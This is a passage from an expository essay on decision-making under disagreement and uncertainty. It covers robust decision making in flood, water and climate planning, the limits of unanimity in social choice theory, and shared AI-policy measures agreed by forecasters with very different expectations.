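Planners have turned this idea into a method. In the World Bank working paper *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (2014), Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues call the usual way of planning "agree on assumptions". The parties first settle on a forecast or a set of probabilities, then look for the option that does best under it. In the alternative, "agree on decisions", analysts first test the options under many assumptions, including those of every party. The parties then look for an option they can all support.

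One of their examples shows how much can depend on the assumptions. In a rough calculation, a system to protect New Orleans from the strongest class of hurricane would cost about $20 billion. With a one-in-500 chance of such a hurricane each year, insurers' estimates of the damage and a 3% discount rate, the expected benefit is $6 billion, and the city shouldn't build it. If climate change and sinking land make such floods five times as likely over the century, the benefit rises to $23 billion. If the full cost of a flood is also three times the insurers' figure, it rises to $46 billion. (At a 7% discount rate the system wouldn't pay for itself under any of these assumptions.)

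Anyone who wants the system built therefore has a reason to argue for a high flood probability, and anyone who doesn't has a reason to argue for a low one. Kalra and colleagues think this leads to bias and gridlock in planning. They also doubt that forecasts deserve so much trust. Nearly all the 1970s projections they show for American energy use in 2000 were too high, because forecasters didn't foresee the 1973 oil shock and the efficiency gains that followed. From 1993 to 2010, economists surveyed each year gave ranges that were supposed to contain the next year's change in GDP 90% of the time. The ranges contained it in 12 of the 18 years.

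The best-known way to agree on decisions is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. It has four steps:

1. Analysts and the people with a stake in the decision set out their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about.
2. The analysts simulate each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which an option misses its goals. If this suggests a better option, they go back to step 1.
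4. The decision-makers weigh the options against each other, asking, for example, how much they would pay for a plan that fails in fewer futures.

They repeat these steps until they agree on a plan. In the last step, someone still has to judge whether the conditions that would make a plan fail are likely enough to matter, but this is much narrower than the general question of what is likely. Suppose a plan for sea dikes fails only if the sea rises faster than expected and many more people move in behind the dikes. The parties then have to discuss how likely that combination is, without settling the rest of their disagreement about the climate.

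*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2020) describes an early application to climate policy. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a mixture of the two. There were far too many combinations of assumptions to test, so they used a search algorithm to find 1,611 that represented the range, then concentrated on the five assumptions that made the most difference. They found that the mixture could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology offered increasing returns to scale or people learned about it by adopting it. Finally, they searched the full range of assumptions for cases that contradicted this result. Someone who doubts the result can say which of its conditions they think is false.

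### A forest and four experts

Kalra and colleagues illustrate the method with a local government that manages a forested river basin. It wants to control floods and supply water to farmers, and it has three plans that combine dams, canals and forest management in different ways. Four experts disagree about the future:

- Expert A thinks it will look like the past.
- Expert B expects more rain and more demand for timber.
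- Expert C expects less rain and more demand for timber.
- Expert D expects less rain and pressure to plant more trees.

The analysts score every plan under every expert's scenario, from −4 for a large loss to +4 for a large gain. Plan 1 is the best of the three if Expert A is right. If Expert B is right, Plan 1 scores −2 because heavy rain brings erosion and floods. Plan 2 scores 3 in that scenario, so Plan 1's regret is 3 − (−2) = 5. Plans 2 and 3 never have a regret above 1.

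So the government can learn a lot about the choice before it decides which expert to believe. Choosing Plan 2 over Plan 1 gains five points if Expert B is right and can't lose more than one point if anyone else is. Let $p$ be the probability that Expert B is right. Plan 2 then has the higher average whenever

$$5p>1-p$$

which means whenever $p$ is more than one in six. People who accept that much can reject Plan 1 together, whatever they think of the other three experts. Expert A might put $p$ lower and still prefer Plan 1, but would give up at most one point by accepting Plan 2.

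Choosing between Plans 2 and 3 matters less, since they are never more than a point apart. Kalra and colleagues note that Plan 3 has a slightly lower average regret, 0.50, if all four scenarios are equally likely. This tiebreaker is equivalent to the averaging rule with equal weights, because ranking plans by average regret always gives the same order as ranking them by average score. Kalra and colleagues also suggest choosing on cost or feasibility, which the experts might find easier to agree on.

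### Water in Southern California and the Great Lakes

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California faced a similar problem when it wanted a long-term plan to supply water reliably at low cost. Projections from 21 climate models ranged from 0.1 to 2.1°C for local warming, and from a 19% fall to an 8% rise for winter rain and snow. Kalra and colleagues report that analysts tested the agency's 2005 plan in 200 futures, which differed in climate, economic and social conditions, costs, and how well the agency carried out the plan. In 120 of them, the cost of supplying water and covering shortages was unacceptably high.

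The plan was most vulnerable when the climate became drier, the agency had less access to imported water, and less rain soaked into the groundwater basin. The agency suggested eight additions that might help, such as using water more efficiently and storing the surplus from wet years. It chose to make its plan more flexible and to expand water recycling and storage early. This reduced the number of high-cost futures from 120 to 25.

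The analysis also helped the agency win support from its ratepayers, even those who doubted climate change. The doubters didn't have to change their minds, because the plan also protected them against other risks, such as losing access to imported water. This is a good example of people agreeing on an action while keeping their different beliefs. But it is weak evidence that the method caused the agreement, because there was no comparable agency that planned in the old way. Lempert, one of the people reporting the analysis's success, also worked on it. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is too new to have much of a track record, since the policies it supports take decades to play out.

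The Great Lakes case shows that a group can go through the whole process without finding an action that passes everywhere. In 2007 the International Joint Commission of the United States and Canada set up a board to review how operators control the flow of water out of Lake Superior. The board chose a method similar to Robust Decision Making instead of looking for the best plan under the most probable future. The method it chose leaves climate forecasts until late in the process.

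First, representatives of shipping, hydropower, boating, environmental groups and various governments said which lake levels they could accept, and for how long. Analysts then worked out which climates would push the lake outside those limits under each plan. They assessed how plausible those climates were only after that, using climate models, historical records, evidence of ancient climates and expert opinion. They gave a range of probabilities for each climate, and board members could rely on the sources they trusted. Some wanted to use only the climate models, and others only the historical record.

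Two plans did best over a very wide range of climates. Even these failed under some quite plausible climate changes, so the board also recommended a programme to monitor the lakes and adjust the rules. The board could agree on this because it didn't have to treat the plan as final. People who disagree about a forecast may accept an imperfect plan more easily if they can revisit it when there is more evidence.

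### Designing an action people can agree on

The initial options often aren't good enough, and much of the work is finding better ones. Kalra and colleagues describe several features to look for. Some options are worthwhile in almost any future, such as repairing leaky water pipes. Others are easy to reverse. A city unsure whether a piece of land will flood can forbid building there now and allow it later, but if it allows building now, it can't easily undo that.

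A cheap safety margin can help people agree. In 2008, water managers in Copenhagen planned drains for 70% more runoff than the city had at the time. They thought this rough figure would cover almost any change in the climate this century, and bigger drains cost little extra at the design stage but a great deal to add later. Someone who expected 10% more rain and someone who expected 50% more could both support the plan.

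A related method, Info-Gap, starts from an estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before a plan becomes unacceptable. The water utility that serves Alameda, an island community of 75,000 people in northern California, used it when deciding whether to build new pipeline crossings from the mainland or strengthen an existing one against earthquakes. Its engineers could ask how far off their estimate of the chance of a pipeline breaking could be before it became too likely that every crossing would fail. They didn't have to agree on the chance of a break to do this.

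### Does counting futures smuggle in probabilities?

Much of this work follows a rule philosophers call *robust satisficing*, which is to choose the option that is good enough across the widest range of futures. The rule is appealing because the choice doesn't depend entirely on one model. Two tax policies might do equally well in the best case and equally badly in the worst, while one of them does much better in between. A rule that compares only worst cases would rank them equally, but Mogensen and Thorstad think most people would want a rule that distinguishes between them.

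Their main doubt is about the word "widest". To say that one plan succeeds in a wider range of futures than another, you have to measure the range. The obvious way is to count futures, but counting each one once looks a lot like giving them all the same probability. In a 1972 paper on planning, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged that their own measure of robustness was equivalent to scoring every acceptable outcome 1 and every other outcome 0, then averaging the scores with equal weights.

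In the reservoir example, holding the water, releasing a lot and keeping the standing schedule are each acceptable under two of the three models, so counting models can't separate them. But splitting the heavy-rain model in two by the storm's direction, the same split that upset equal weights, makes releasing a lot acceptable under three of the four models and the other two actions under only two. Releasing some water is acceptable under every model with or without the split, so its acceptability doesn't depend on how the models are counted.

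Some planners count sets of probabilities instead of futures. They call a plan robust if its average result is good enough under most of the sets that the evidence allows. Savage objected to this kind of approach. If the operator thinks the probability of heavy rain is either 10% or 40%, and that each figure is equally likely to be right, then the operator has a single probability, 25%, and might as well use it to calculate the plan's average result.

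Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the objection assumes exactly one weighting is correct and the operator doesn't know which. But if the evidence is too thin to support any precise figure, the reasonable attitude may be to adopt the whole range from 10% to 40%. In that case, none of the weightings is a candidate for the truth, and a measure of how many of them favour a plan isn't a probability.

They aren't sure how many people this will persuade. People who use Robust Decision Making often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests they think there is a correct figure. And the reply doesn't work for people who count futures, because exactly one future will come true. The Southern California analysts counted futures, so their 25 out of 200 is open to the objection and can't be read as a 12.5% chance of failure. But if those 25 futures were all among the original 120, the new plan is more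 reliable than the old one however the futures are weighted. The agency would need probabilities only to decide whether it was worth paying to deal with the remaining 25.

### Why settle for good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad also challenge the "satisficing" half of the name. The economist Herbert Simon used the word for a way of searching in which you set a standard, look at options one at a time, and stop at the first that meets it. This saves the effort of looking further. But people who use Robust Decision Making compare plans side by side, and it isn't obvious why they should accept one that is merely good enough when a better one is available. Taken literally, the rule would allow a climate policy that keeps emissions and costs within limits in enough futures, even if another policy would reduce both further in every future.

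One answer is to require plans to be good enough across a wide range of futures, then use other criteria to choose among those that are. The government could start by discarding any plan that another plan beats in every future.

Mogensen and Thorstad also give an answer from voting theory. Imagine that each set of probabilities is a voter. Under plurality voting, each voter chooses only its favourite option. Suppose 60% favour combining a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% favour the tax alone, so the combination wins. If someone then proposes a second version of the combination with a more generous subsidy, the 60% may split evenly between the two versions, in which case the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, each voter supports every option it considers good enough. Most voters who like one version of the combination will probably approve of the other too, so adding it doesn't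 make the tax alone win.

If we treated the three reservoir models as voters, plurality voting would give two votes to holding the water, one to releasing a lot and none to releasing some. Under approval voting, releasing some water would get all three votes and win. Approval voting fits the problem well because the three people who run the reservoir want an option they can all accept and don't expect it to be anyone's favourite.

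The argument works only if the standard is fixed. Many applications of Robust Decision Making define "good enough" as low regret, which depends on the other options available, so adding an option can change whether an existing one passes. Mogensen and Thorstad think planners should use an absolute standard instead, especially when a catastrophe is possible. If nothing could prevent a runaway greenhouse effect, every policy might have zero regret even though the result would be a catastrophe. They also concede that approval voting may not be the best system. Some other way of combining the votes, without a threshold, might do better than both.

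### AI policy without a shared forecast

People who work on AI policy have disagreed for years about whether to concentrate on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance, or on the dangers of much more capable future systems. Some researchers have proposed incompletely theorized agreements between the two groups. They think such agreements make sense when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a decision is urgent. Both groups might, for instance, support measures against AI-generated disinformation, restrictions on military AI, or norms about publishing research that others could misuse.

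The proposal acknowledges three weaknesses. An agreement that skips the underlying dispute can break down without warning, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also end the conversation too early, if more discussion would have led both groups to prefer a different policy. And it may produce only a vague principle, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly, which is no more useful than the resolution to manage the storm responsibly. The proposal recommends sticking to specific policies.

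In November 2025, the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams published a list of their own in Asterisk. At the time, the *AI 2027* team's median dates for "strong AGI" were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Strong AGI here means AI systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

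The project began at a two-day workshop in July 2025, where the participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The essay they later wrote with other colleagues includes several policies that both teams support, often for different reasons. In the table, "alignment" means training AI systems to behave in line with people's values and expectations.

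| Measure | Why the *AI 2027* team supports it | Why Narayanan and Kapoor support it |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in alignment research | It is essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail as AI systems surpass people | It helps, alongside other ways of controlling AI systems |
| Develop controls that work even if alignment fails | They are useful for weaker AI systems | They help manage the effects of AI systems in use |
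| Keep AI systems from running critical systems on their own | Nobody can yet give enough assurance that an AI system is safe, though this may change | Controlling AI systems should remain a job for people |
| Make AI development more open and watch for secret leaps in ability | Automating AI research could set off an explosion in ability | They doubt that this will happen but accept that they could be wrong, and openness helps anyway |

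The two teams give joint reasons for other measures. They want independent audits and whistleblower protection so that outsiders can check how safely companies are working. They want more technical experts in government, who could evaluate AI systems that affect national security and organise defences that companies can't provide. They also think AI spreading through the economy is generally good, because people benefit from it directly, learn more about its risks, and can use it to defend themselves against attacks.

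The two teams' forecasts for the next few years overlap, and much of their disagreement is about what comes later. One team can therefore be right without the other's model being completely wrong, which was not the case for the three people at the reservoir. This overlap makes it easier for the teams to agree on what to do now.

### A shared forecast that failed

The essay also contains joint forecasts, including one that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast turned out to be wrong in 2026, when AI systems proved a series of open problems in mathematics. Both teams had accepted it, although the *AI 2027* team did so only narrowly, as part of a wider prediction that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

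None of the measures seems to have depended on whether AI systems can make discoveries. Company secrecy and a shortage of experts in government are no less of a problem if AI systems can prove theorems. The case for keeping AI systems away from nuclear weapons rests on how little anyone can guarantee about their behaviour, and a mathematical proof doesn't change that. The case for watching for secret leaps in ability has become stronger, since AI systems that can make discoveries might also speed up AI research.

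The agreement that AI should spread through the economy is more likely to break down. Both teams expected industries to hand tasks to AI gradually until strong AGI arrived, giving people time to adapt. If progress is faster, the *AI 2027* team may want to slow the spread while Narayanan and Kapoor still want to encourage it. Timing could also be a problem for the other measures. A government that expects to have until 2029 to hire and train experts might plan differently if it had only a year.

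Still, this favours agreeing on actions. If the two teams had first agreed on a forecast and derived their policies from it, they would have had to start again in 2026. Because they mostly chose measures that made sense under both accounts, they could both be wrong about the same thing and still keep most of the list. They also hadn't given up on settling the dispute, and said they were working on measurements that would help show which of the two futures was coming.

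### Where the list runs out

Agreeing on who should have access to powerful AI systems is harder. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that compromise is unlikely to work here. If superintelligent AI is coming, it may be safest to let only a few closely watched organisations build powerful AI systems. If AI is a normal technology, this restriction would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. Letting anyone download and run powerful systems would spread power more widely and help people defend themselves against ordinary misuse, but it could also release something nobody can control.

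The reservoir's gate can be left half open, which is acceptable under every storm model. Access to AI may have no equivalent middle option. A company can't take back an AI system once it has published it for anyone to download, so a policy of publishing only some systems could combine the dangers of publishing every system with those of publishing none.

Averaging would give an answer, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject it. They argue that there is no set of similar past events from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, and no precise theory from which to calculate it. In practice, forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. They prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong, and they sort policies for making society more resilient into four groups:

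- Strengthening society in general, for example by protecting the free press.
- Building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
- Measures that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems and a duty to report accidents.
- Measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI system harder to control, such as encouraging companies to publish their AI systems.

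They hope that people with very different expectations can agree on the first three groups, but they also recommend going ahead cautiously with the fourth, while staying ready to change course. That recommendation relies on their own world model. Someone who expects superintelligence could apply the same test and object that publishing an AI system is very hard to reverse and isn't harmless if the assumption behind it is wrong. Agreeing on actions gives the two camps many things to do together, but it doesn't help either of them decide what to do about the policy they disagree on most.

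Two 2026 RAND papers look for common ground at the level of national strategy. Predd and colleagues argue that people who want to develop AI as fast as possible and people who see it as a threat to human survival both need the same two things if humanity is to benefit from AI. People must be able to live alongside AI systems and keep meaningful control over their own lives, and relations between rival powers must be stable enough to make that possible. They think even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures in which they can no longer determine their own course.

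This is closer to Rawls than to Sunstein, because it is an agreement about general aims. Both camps could endorse it and still disagree about whether to build the next AI system, since each could say that its own policy is the way to keep people in control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) comes nearer to a plan. It advises the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' military uses of AI. The measures are meant to reduce the risk of disaster whatever course AGI takes, and the paper presents them as an alternative both to trying to win the race and to slowing it down. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both support them, though they would probably disagree about how much to spend this year.

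## Does agreement count when the reasons conflict?

Suppose the three people who run the reservoir send their order to a regional authority for approval. The authority sees that all three signed despite disagreeing completely about the storm, and may take this as a strong reason to approve. This reasoning follows the Pareto principle in economics, under which anyone who judges on a group's behalf should prefer one option to another if everyone in the group does.

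Mongin (2005), in *Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle*, argues that whether agreement counts depends on why people agree. If they share a preference and the reasons for it, an observer can adopt those reasons. If they share the preference but their reasons conflict, he calls the unanimity spurious and thinks it doesn't bind the observer.

### The bridge and the duel

Mongin's main example is a poor country with old traditions of handicraft and farming. Its neighbour across the river has modernised quickly and damaged its own traditions and environment in the process. An international organisation will pay for a bridge if the people of the poor country want one, and all of them do. Some think their way of life is backward, and hope that goods, people and techniques from across the river will replace it. The others treasure their way of life and expect the bridge to preserve it while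 making life a little more convenient, because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses.

Mongin says the organisation shouldn't base its case for the bridge on this unanimity. An observer needs reasons for preferring the bridge, and people's preference for it isn't itself a reason, since they may not have thought about its effects. An observer who only speaks for the group has to take those reasons from its members. But some members want the bridge because they think it will destroy the old way of life, and others because they think it won't. The observer could side with either camp and support the bridge, but the case would then rest on that camp's reasons and not on the unanimity.

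Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a starker example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel, though either could back out. Each scores winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so a man should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths (about 83%). Both want to fight because each is at least 85% sure he will win.

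The two duelists can't both be right. If $p$ is the chance that one of them wins, he can expect $6p-5$ from the duel and his opponent can expect $1-6p$. These add up to −4 whatever $p$ is. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the men's agreement can't justify the duel, not that society should forbid it.

### How averaging can overturn a unanimous choice

Metschl's *Agents in Discord* adapts an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Alice and Bob have to choose between two options, x and y, whose results depend on which of two states the world is in.

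| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bob's probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Alice's score for x | 10 | 3 |
| Alice's score for y | 1 | 6 |
| Bob's score for x | 2 | 9 |
| Bob's score for y | 9 | 2 |

Alice expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 from x and 5.0 from y. Bob expects 4.1 from x and 6.9 from y, so they both prefer y.

Suppose a mediator treats them equally by averaging their beliefs and, separately, their scores. The averaged probabilities are 0.45 for state 1 and 0.55 for state 2. The averaged score for x is 6 in both states, while y gets 5 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The mediator therefore expects 6 from x and 4.45 from y, and picks x, which neither of them wants.

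To see why, we can score the options with one person's beliefs and the other's values:

| | Alice's beliefs | Bob's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's values | y wins by 0.6 | x wins by 5.4 |
| Bob's values | x wins by 4.2 | y wins by 2.8 |

Alice and Bob each consider only their own combination of beliefs and values. The mediator's method weights all four combinations equally, and x scores higher than y in two of them, by wide margins. Alice could object that nobody holds either of those two combinations. The mediator can answer that they still matter, because if Bob is right about the world, y is 5.4 points worse than x by Alice's own standard.

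Such cases are common, at least in theory. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, two people will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices if their probabilities differ at all and they rank just two outcomes in opposite ways.

### Why no rule can respect every agreement

In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed that a mediator might find few better methods than simple averaging, and Mongin later extended the result to Savage's framework. Suppose every member of a group follows Savage's axioms, and the group wants to combine their probabilities and values into one set of each while respecting every unanimous preference. If the members differ enough in both beliefs and values, the group can do this only if one member is a kind of dictator, whose probabilities or values become the group's whatever the others think.

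*Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which two people agree on a plan because their beliefs conflict. In a simplified version, a farmer and a miller want the same grant, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Under plan A, the farmer gets it if the season is wet and the miller gets it if the season is dry. Plan B is the reverse. The farmer thinks a wet season is 75% likely and the miller thinks a dry season is 75% likely, so both prefer plan A. But a planner who cares equally about them would rank the plans equally, whatever the planner believes about the weather, because one of them gets the grant either way.

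Giving the farmer more weight doesn't solve the planner's problem. Someone could replace the grant with lottery tickets that give the miller better odds, and adjust the odds until the planner was indifferent again. The farmer and the miller would still both prefer plan A. The planner can avoid such cases only by giving one of them no weight.

According to Mongin, most writers respond by giving up the Pareto principle, because they think a planner's choices must be consistent. His argument about reasons reaches the same conclusion without assuming that the planner is Bayesian.

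### What shared values and overlapping beliefs recover

Gilboa and colleagues keep part of the principle by asking the group to respect unanimity only when everyone accepts the probabilities of the options' outcomes, as with a fair coin. They proved that a group meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted combination of its members' probabilities and its values are a weighted combination of its members' values. The mediator's method meets the condition, and the mediator may still overrule Alice and Bob because they disagree about the odds.

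In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) consider people who hold a range of probabilities and prefer an option only if it does better under every probability in that range, as in Bewley's rule. In their example, the European Commission is judging a climate policy. The French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. To respect every preference the two governments share and give weight to both, the Commission can use only probabilities that both find plausible, those from 40% to 50%.

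To see why, suppose the Commission put the chance of such warming at 55%. Take a measure that affects only France and is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 52%. France is sure it wants the measure and Britain doesn't mind, but the Commission would reject it.

If the ranges don't overlap, the Commission has to ignore one of the governments or give up respecting some of their agreements. Danan and colleagues suggest respecting agreement only about policies whose possible outcomes both governments value the same way. The Commission can then use any weighted average of probabilities the governments find plausible, here anything from 10% to 60%. It could do the same if the French range were only 10% to 30%.

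Overlapping ranges help less if people find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proved that the planner must then ignore someone unless there is a probability that everyone considers *most* plausible. If France's best guess were 30% and Britain's 50%, the planner would have to ignore one of them, even though their ranges overlap from 40% to 50%. The same would be true if their best guesses differed only slightly.

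### Shared doubts can be spurious too

People who follow Bewley's rule often withhold judgement, and a group might want to respect their doubts as well as their preferences. It seems reasonable to require that if no member judges one option to be at least as good as another, the group doesn't either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that this requirement brings back spurious unanimity, even when everyone has the same range of beliefs.

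In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob (not the Bob in the earlier table), compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. If international affairs go one way, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob. If they go the other way, it is worth −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob. Both think the probability of the outcome Ann likes is between 20% and 80%.

Ann won't say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because at 80% she expects to gain 10 from the reform. Bob won't say it either, because he expects to gain 10 at 20%, the opposite end of their shared range of beliefs. Yet the average of their scores for the reform is −20 however international affairs turn out, so a planner who weights them equally will prefer the status quo at every probability and override a doubt that both of them have.

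Kurata and Nakamura proved that a group can respect every shared doubt only if it ignores all but one member's values, or if everyone whose values it counts holds the same single probability. They too solve the problem by looking only at options whose outcomes everyone values alike. Suppose the reform is now worth 30 to both politicians in the good case and −70 to both in the bad case, so it is worth doing only if the good case is more than 70% likely. Ann puts that chance at 60% to 80% and Bob at 20% to 30%. Both have grounds for doubt, but a group that used only Ann's 80% would approve the reform. To respect their doubts, the group must keep at least one probability between 30% and 60% in its set of probabilities.

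The worst-case rule has a similar problem, which Danan and colleagues (2014) call "spurious hedging". Suppose the farmer and the miller both put the chance of a wet season between 25% and 75%, and someone offers to replace plan A with a coin toss for the grant. Under the worst-case rule, plan A is worth only a 25% chance of the grant to each of them, so both prefer the coin toss. But each is guarding against the weather that would suit the other.

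### One standard, many models

The trouble in these examples comes from differences in values. An AI system that is unsure how the world works usually faces a simpler problem, because it can score every action by one standard under all its models. Let $D_i=u(a,m_i)-u(b,m_i)$ be the margin by which action $a$ beats action $b$ under model $m_i$. Under the averaging rule, the difference between the two actions is

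$$V(a)-V(b)=\sum_i w_i\,D_i$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the average margin can't be smaller than the smallest $D_i$. If $a$ beats $b$ under every model, then every $D_i$ is positive, and so is the average margin, whatever the weights are. People can therefore reject $b$ without first settling the weights.

The argument also works if each "model" is one person's weighting of several models. The operator who gave mild rain, heavy rain and drought weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 prefers releasing some water to the standing schedule by 7 points. The colleague with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 prefers it by 19 points. Under any mixture of their weights, releasing some water beats the schedule by 7 to 19 points, so they can reject the schedule without deciding whose weights are better. They still can't use this argument to choose between holding the water and releasing a lot,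 because they rank those two actions differently.

People who reject averaging can accept this conclusion too. If $a$ beats $b$ under every model, it also has a better worst-case score and a smaller maximum regret, so none of the three rules would pick $b$ over $a$.

This also answers Mongin's demand for a reason. He considers a rule that would respect agreement only when people rank both the probabilities and the outcomes the same way, a condition the rival storm models don't meet. But if any model on the list is right, $a$ is the better action by the shared standard. An observer can accept that reason without deciding which model is right.

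Agreement can be misleading when the parties have seen different evidence. Mongin illustrates this with an urn of black balls and a few white ones, say 5%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even.

Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, and so thinks there is a 95% chance that the number of white balls drawn is odd. Suppose both people answer "odd". Any weighted average of their probabilities is also 95%. But only someone who drew a white ball would answer "odd", so both drew white, and the number is two, which is even.

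In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call this problem "complementary ignorance" and point out that the rule of Gilboa and colleagues has it too. A single agent that tests all its models against the same observations avoids the problem. Several AI systems with separate data might not, so it makes sense for them to exchange evidence before anyone counts their votes.

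### When beliefs and values both differ

With several standards, there is a margin for every pairing of beliefs and values. Let $D_{ij}$ be the margin by which $a$ beats $b$ on person $i$'s beliefs and person $j$'s values. If a planner gives weights $w_i$ to the beliefs and $v_j$ to the values, the overall margin is

$$\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,v_j\,D_{ij}$$

Unanimity guarantees that the margins $D_{11}$, $D_{22}$ and so on are positive, because each person uses their own beliefs with their own values. The mixed margins, which pair one person's beliefs with another's values, can still be negative. For Alice and Bob, the margins in favour of y are 0.6 and 2.8 on their own pairings but −5.4 and −4.2 on the mixed ones, so the average of all four is −1.55.

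If everyone has the same values, $D_{ij}$ doesn't depend on $j$, so the mixed margins are positive as well. They are also positive if everyone has the same precise beliefs, because $D_{ij}$ then doesn't depend on $i$. Averaging can overturn a unanimous preference only when people differ in both values and beliefs.

This weakens another of Mongin's claims, that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. In a variant of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. Cynics want the old way of life to go and dislike the poor getting richer, while sentimentalists feel the opposite. Each group thinks the good outweighs the bad, so both support the bridge. Mongin still thinks the observer isn't bound to agree. But the two groups have the same beliefs, so every weighted average of their values favours the bridge, and nobody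 will find out later that they were mistaken. The only remaining objection is that their reasons conflict, and that objection seems much weaker here than in the duel.

Metschl describes a practical test proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi. Each person keeps their own values but rescores the options using each other person's beliefs, and the group counts a preference only if it holds under every swap. In the formula, no $D_{ij}$ can then be negative, so no choice of weights can overturn the result. The duel fails this test because neither man would fight if he accepted his opponent's view of the odds.

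A case from the 2014 paper by Danan and colleagues shows how the test could work in policy. A country is deciding whether to install an expensive system to protect its fish from predators that will arrive if the sea warms by 3°C or more. With less warming, the system would reduce the catch. The fishing industry expects at least 4°C and wants the system. The technology industry expects only 2°C, but it also wants the system because its companies would build it. If the fishing industry rescored the system using the technology industry's forecast, it would withdraw its support. The country would then know that it must settle the forecast before using this agreement as a reason to build.

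Levi's test has drawbacks. Metschl notes that people may see no point in judging an option from a view they are convinced is false, and sometimes the test leaves no shared preference. Alternatively, the planner can fix a single set of values and prefer one policy to another only if it does better under every mixture of people's beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out that this criterion, which the economist Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed, can leave policies unranked.

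### The case for honouring the agreement anyway

Defenders of agreement can reply to Mongin that the three people at the reservoir may be signing only to give their consent, not to offer evidence that the order is wise. Mongin himself separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. A candidate might win every vote even though many voters preferred someone else and voted tactically. Mongin accepts that this result is legitimate. He thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for democracy, but not one that calls democratic sovereignty into question.

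Metschl adds that people may insist on their shared choice even when they know their reasons conflict, and that it isn't clear how far a planner may overrule them. If Alice and Bob have heard each other out and still want y, it looks presumptuous for a mediator to impose x because their averaged opinions favor it.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out how an AI system based on this view would act. Two people with different beliefs and values build a machine to act for both of them. They want a policy that no change could improve for one of them without making it worse for the other, with each person judging by their own beliefs and values. Critch shows that the machine must judge each person's interests using that person's own beliefs. It must also shift priority over time towards whoever has better predicted what it observes. Suppose the operator puts the chance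 of heavy rain at 10%, the colleague puts it at 70%, and the machine starts by giving them equal priority. If heavy rain comes, the colleague's interests will count seven times as much as the operator's from then on.

Both people could accept this in advance because each expects to be the better predictor. In effect, the machine settles a bet between them, and whoever was wrong loses influence just when the mistake becomes obvious. If a machine had to choose between the duel and no duel on these terms, it would let the men fight. Their consent may be enough to make that legitimate if only the two of them are affected, but it doesn't make the result good.

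Defenders can also argue that an agreement may be stable even when the reasons behind it conflict, though that depends on what the conflict is about. Levi describes a Catholic and a communist who both think a national health plan that excludes abortion is better than no plan. Their aims differ, but both can keep supporting the plan if it works exactly as they expect.

Agreements based on conflicting predictions are more fragile. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds majority rule because each camp believes more than two thirds of voters are on its side. The vote will prove at least one camp wrong, and that camp may then want a different rule.

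### Which uses of the unanimity rule the objection reaches

Mongin's objection mostly doesn't apply to an AI system that checks an action against several models of its own. SafeCommit and the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues studied each apply a single standard of safety across conflicting worlds or theories.

The objection also doesn't apply to consensus sampling, because the bound on risk there doesn't depend on why the AI systems favour an output, or on whether they have reasons at all.

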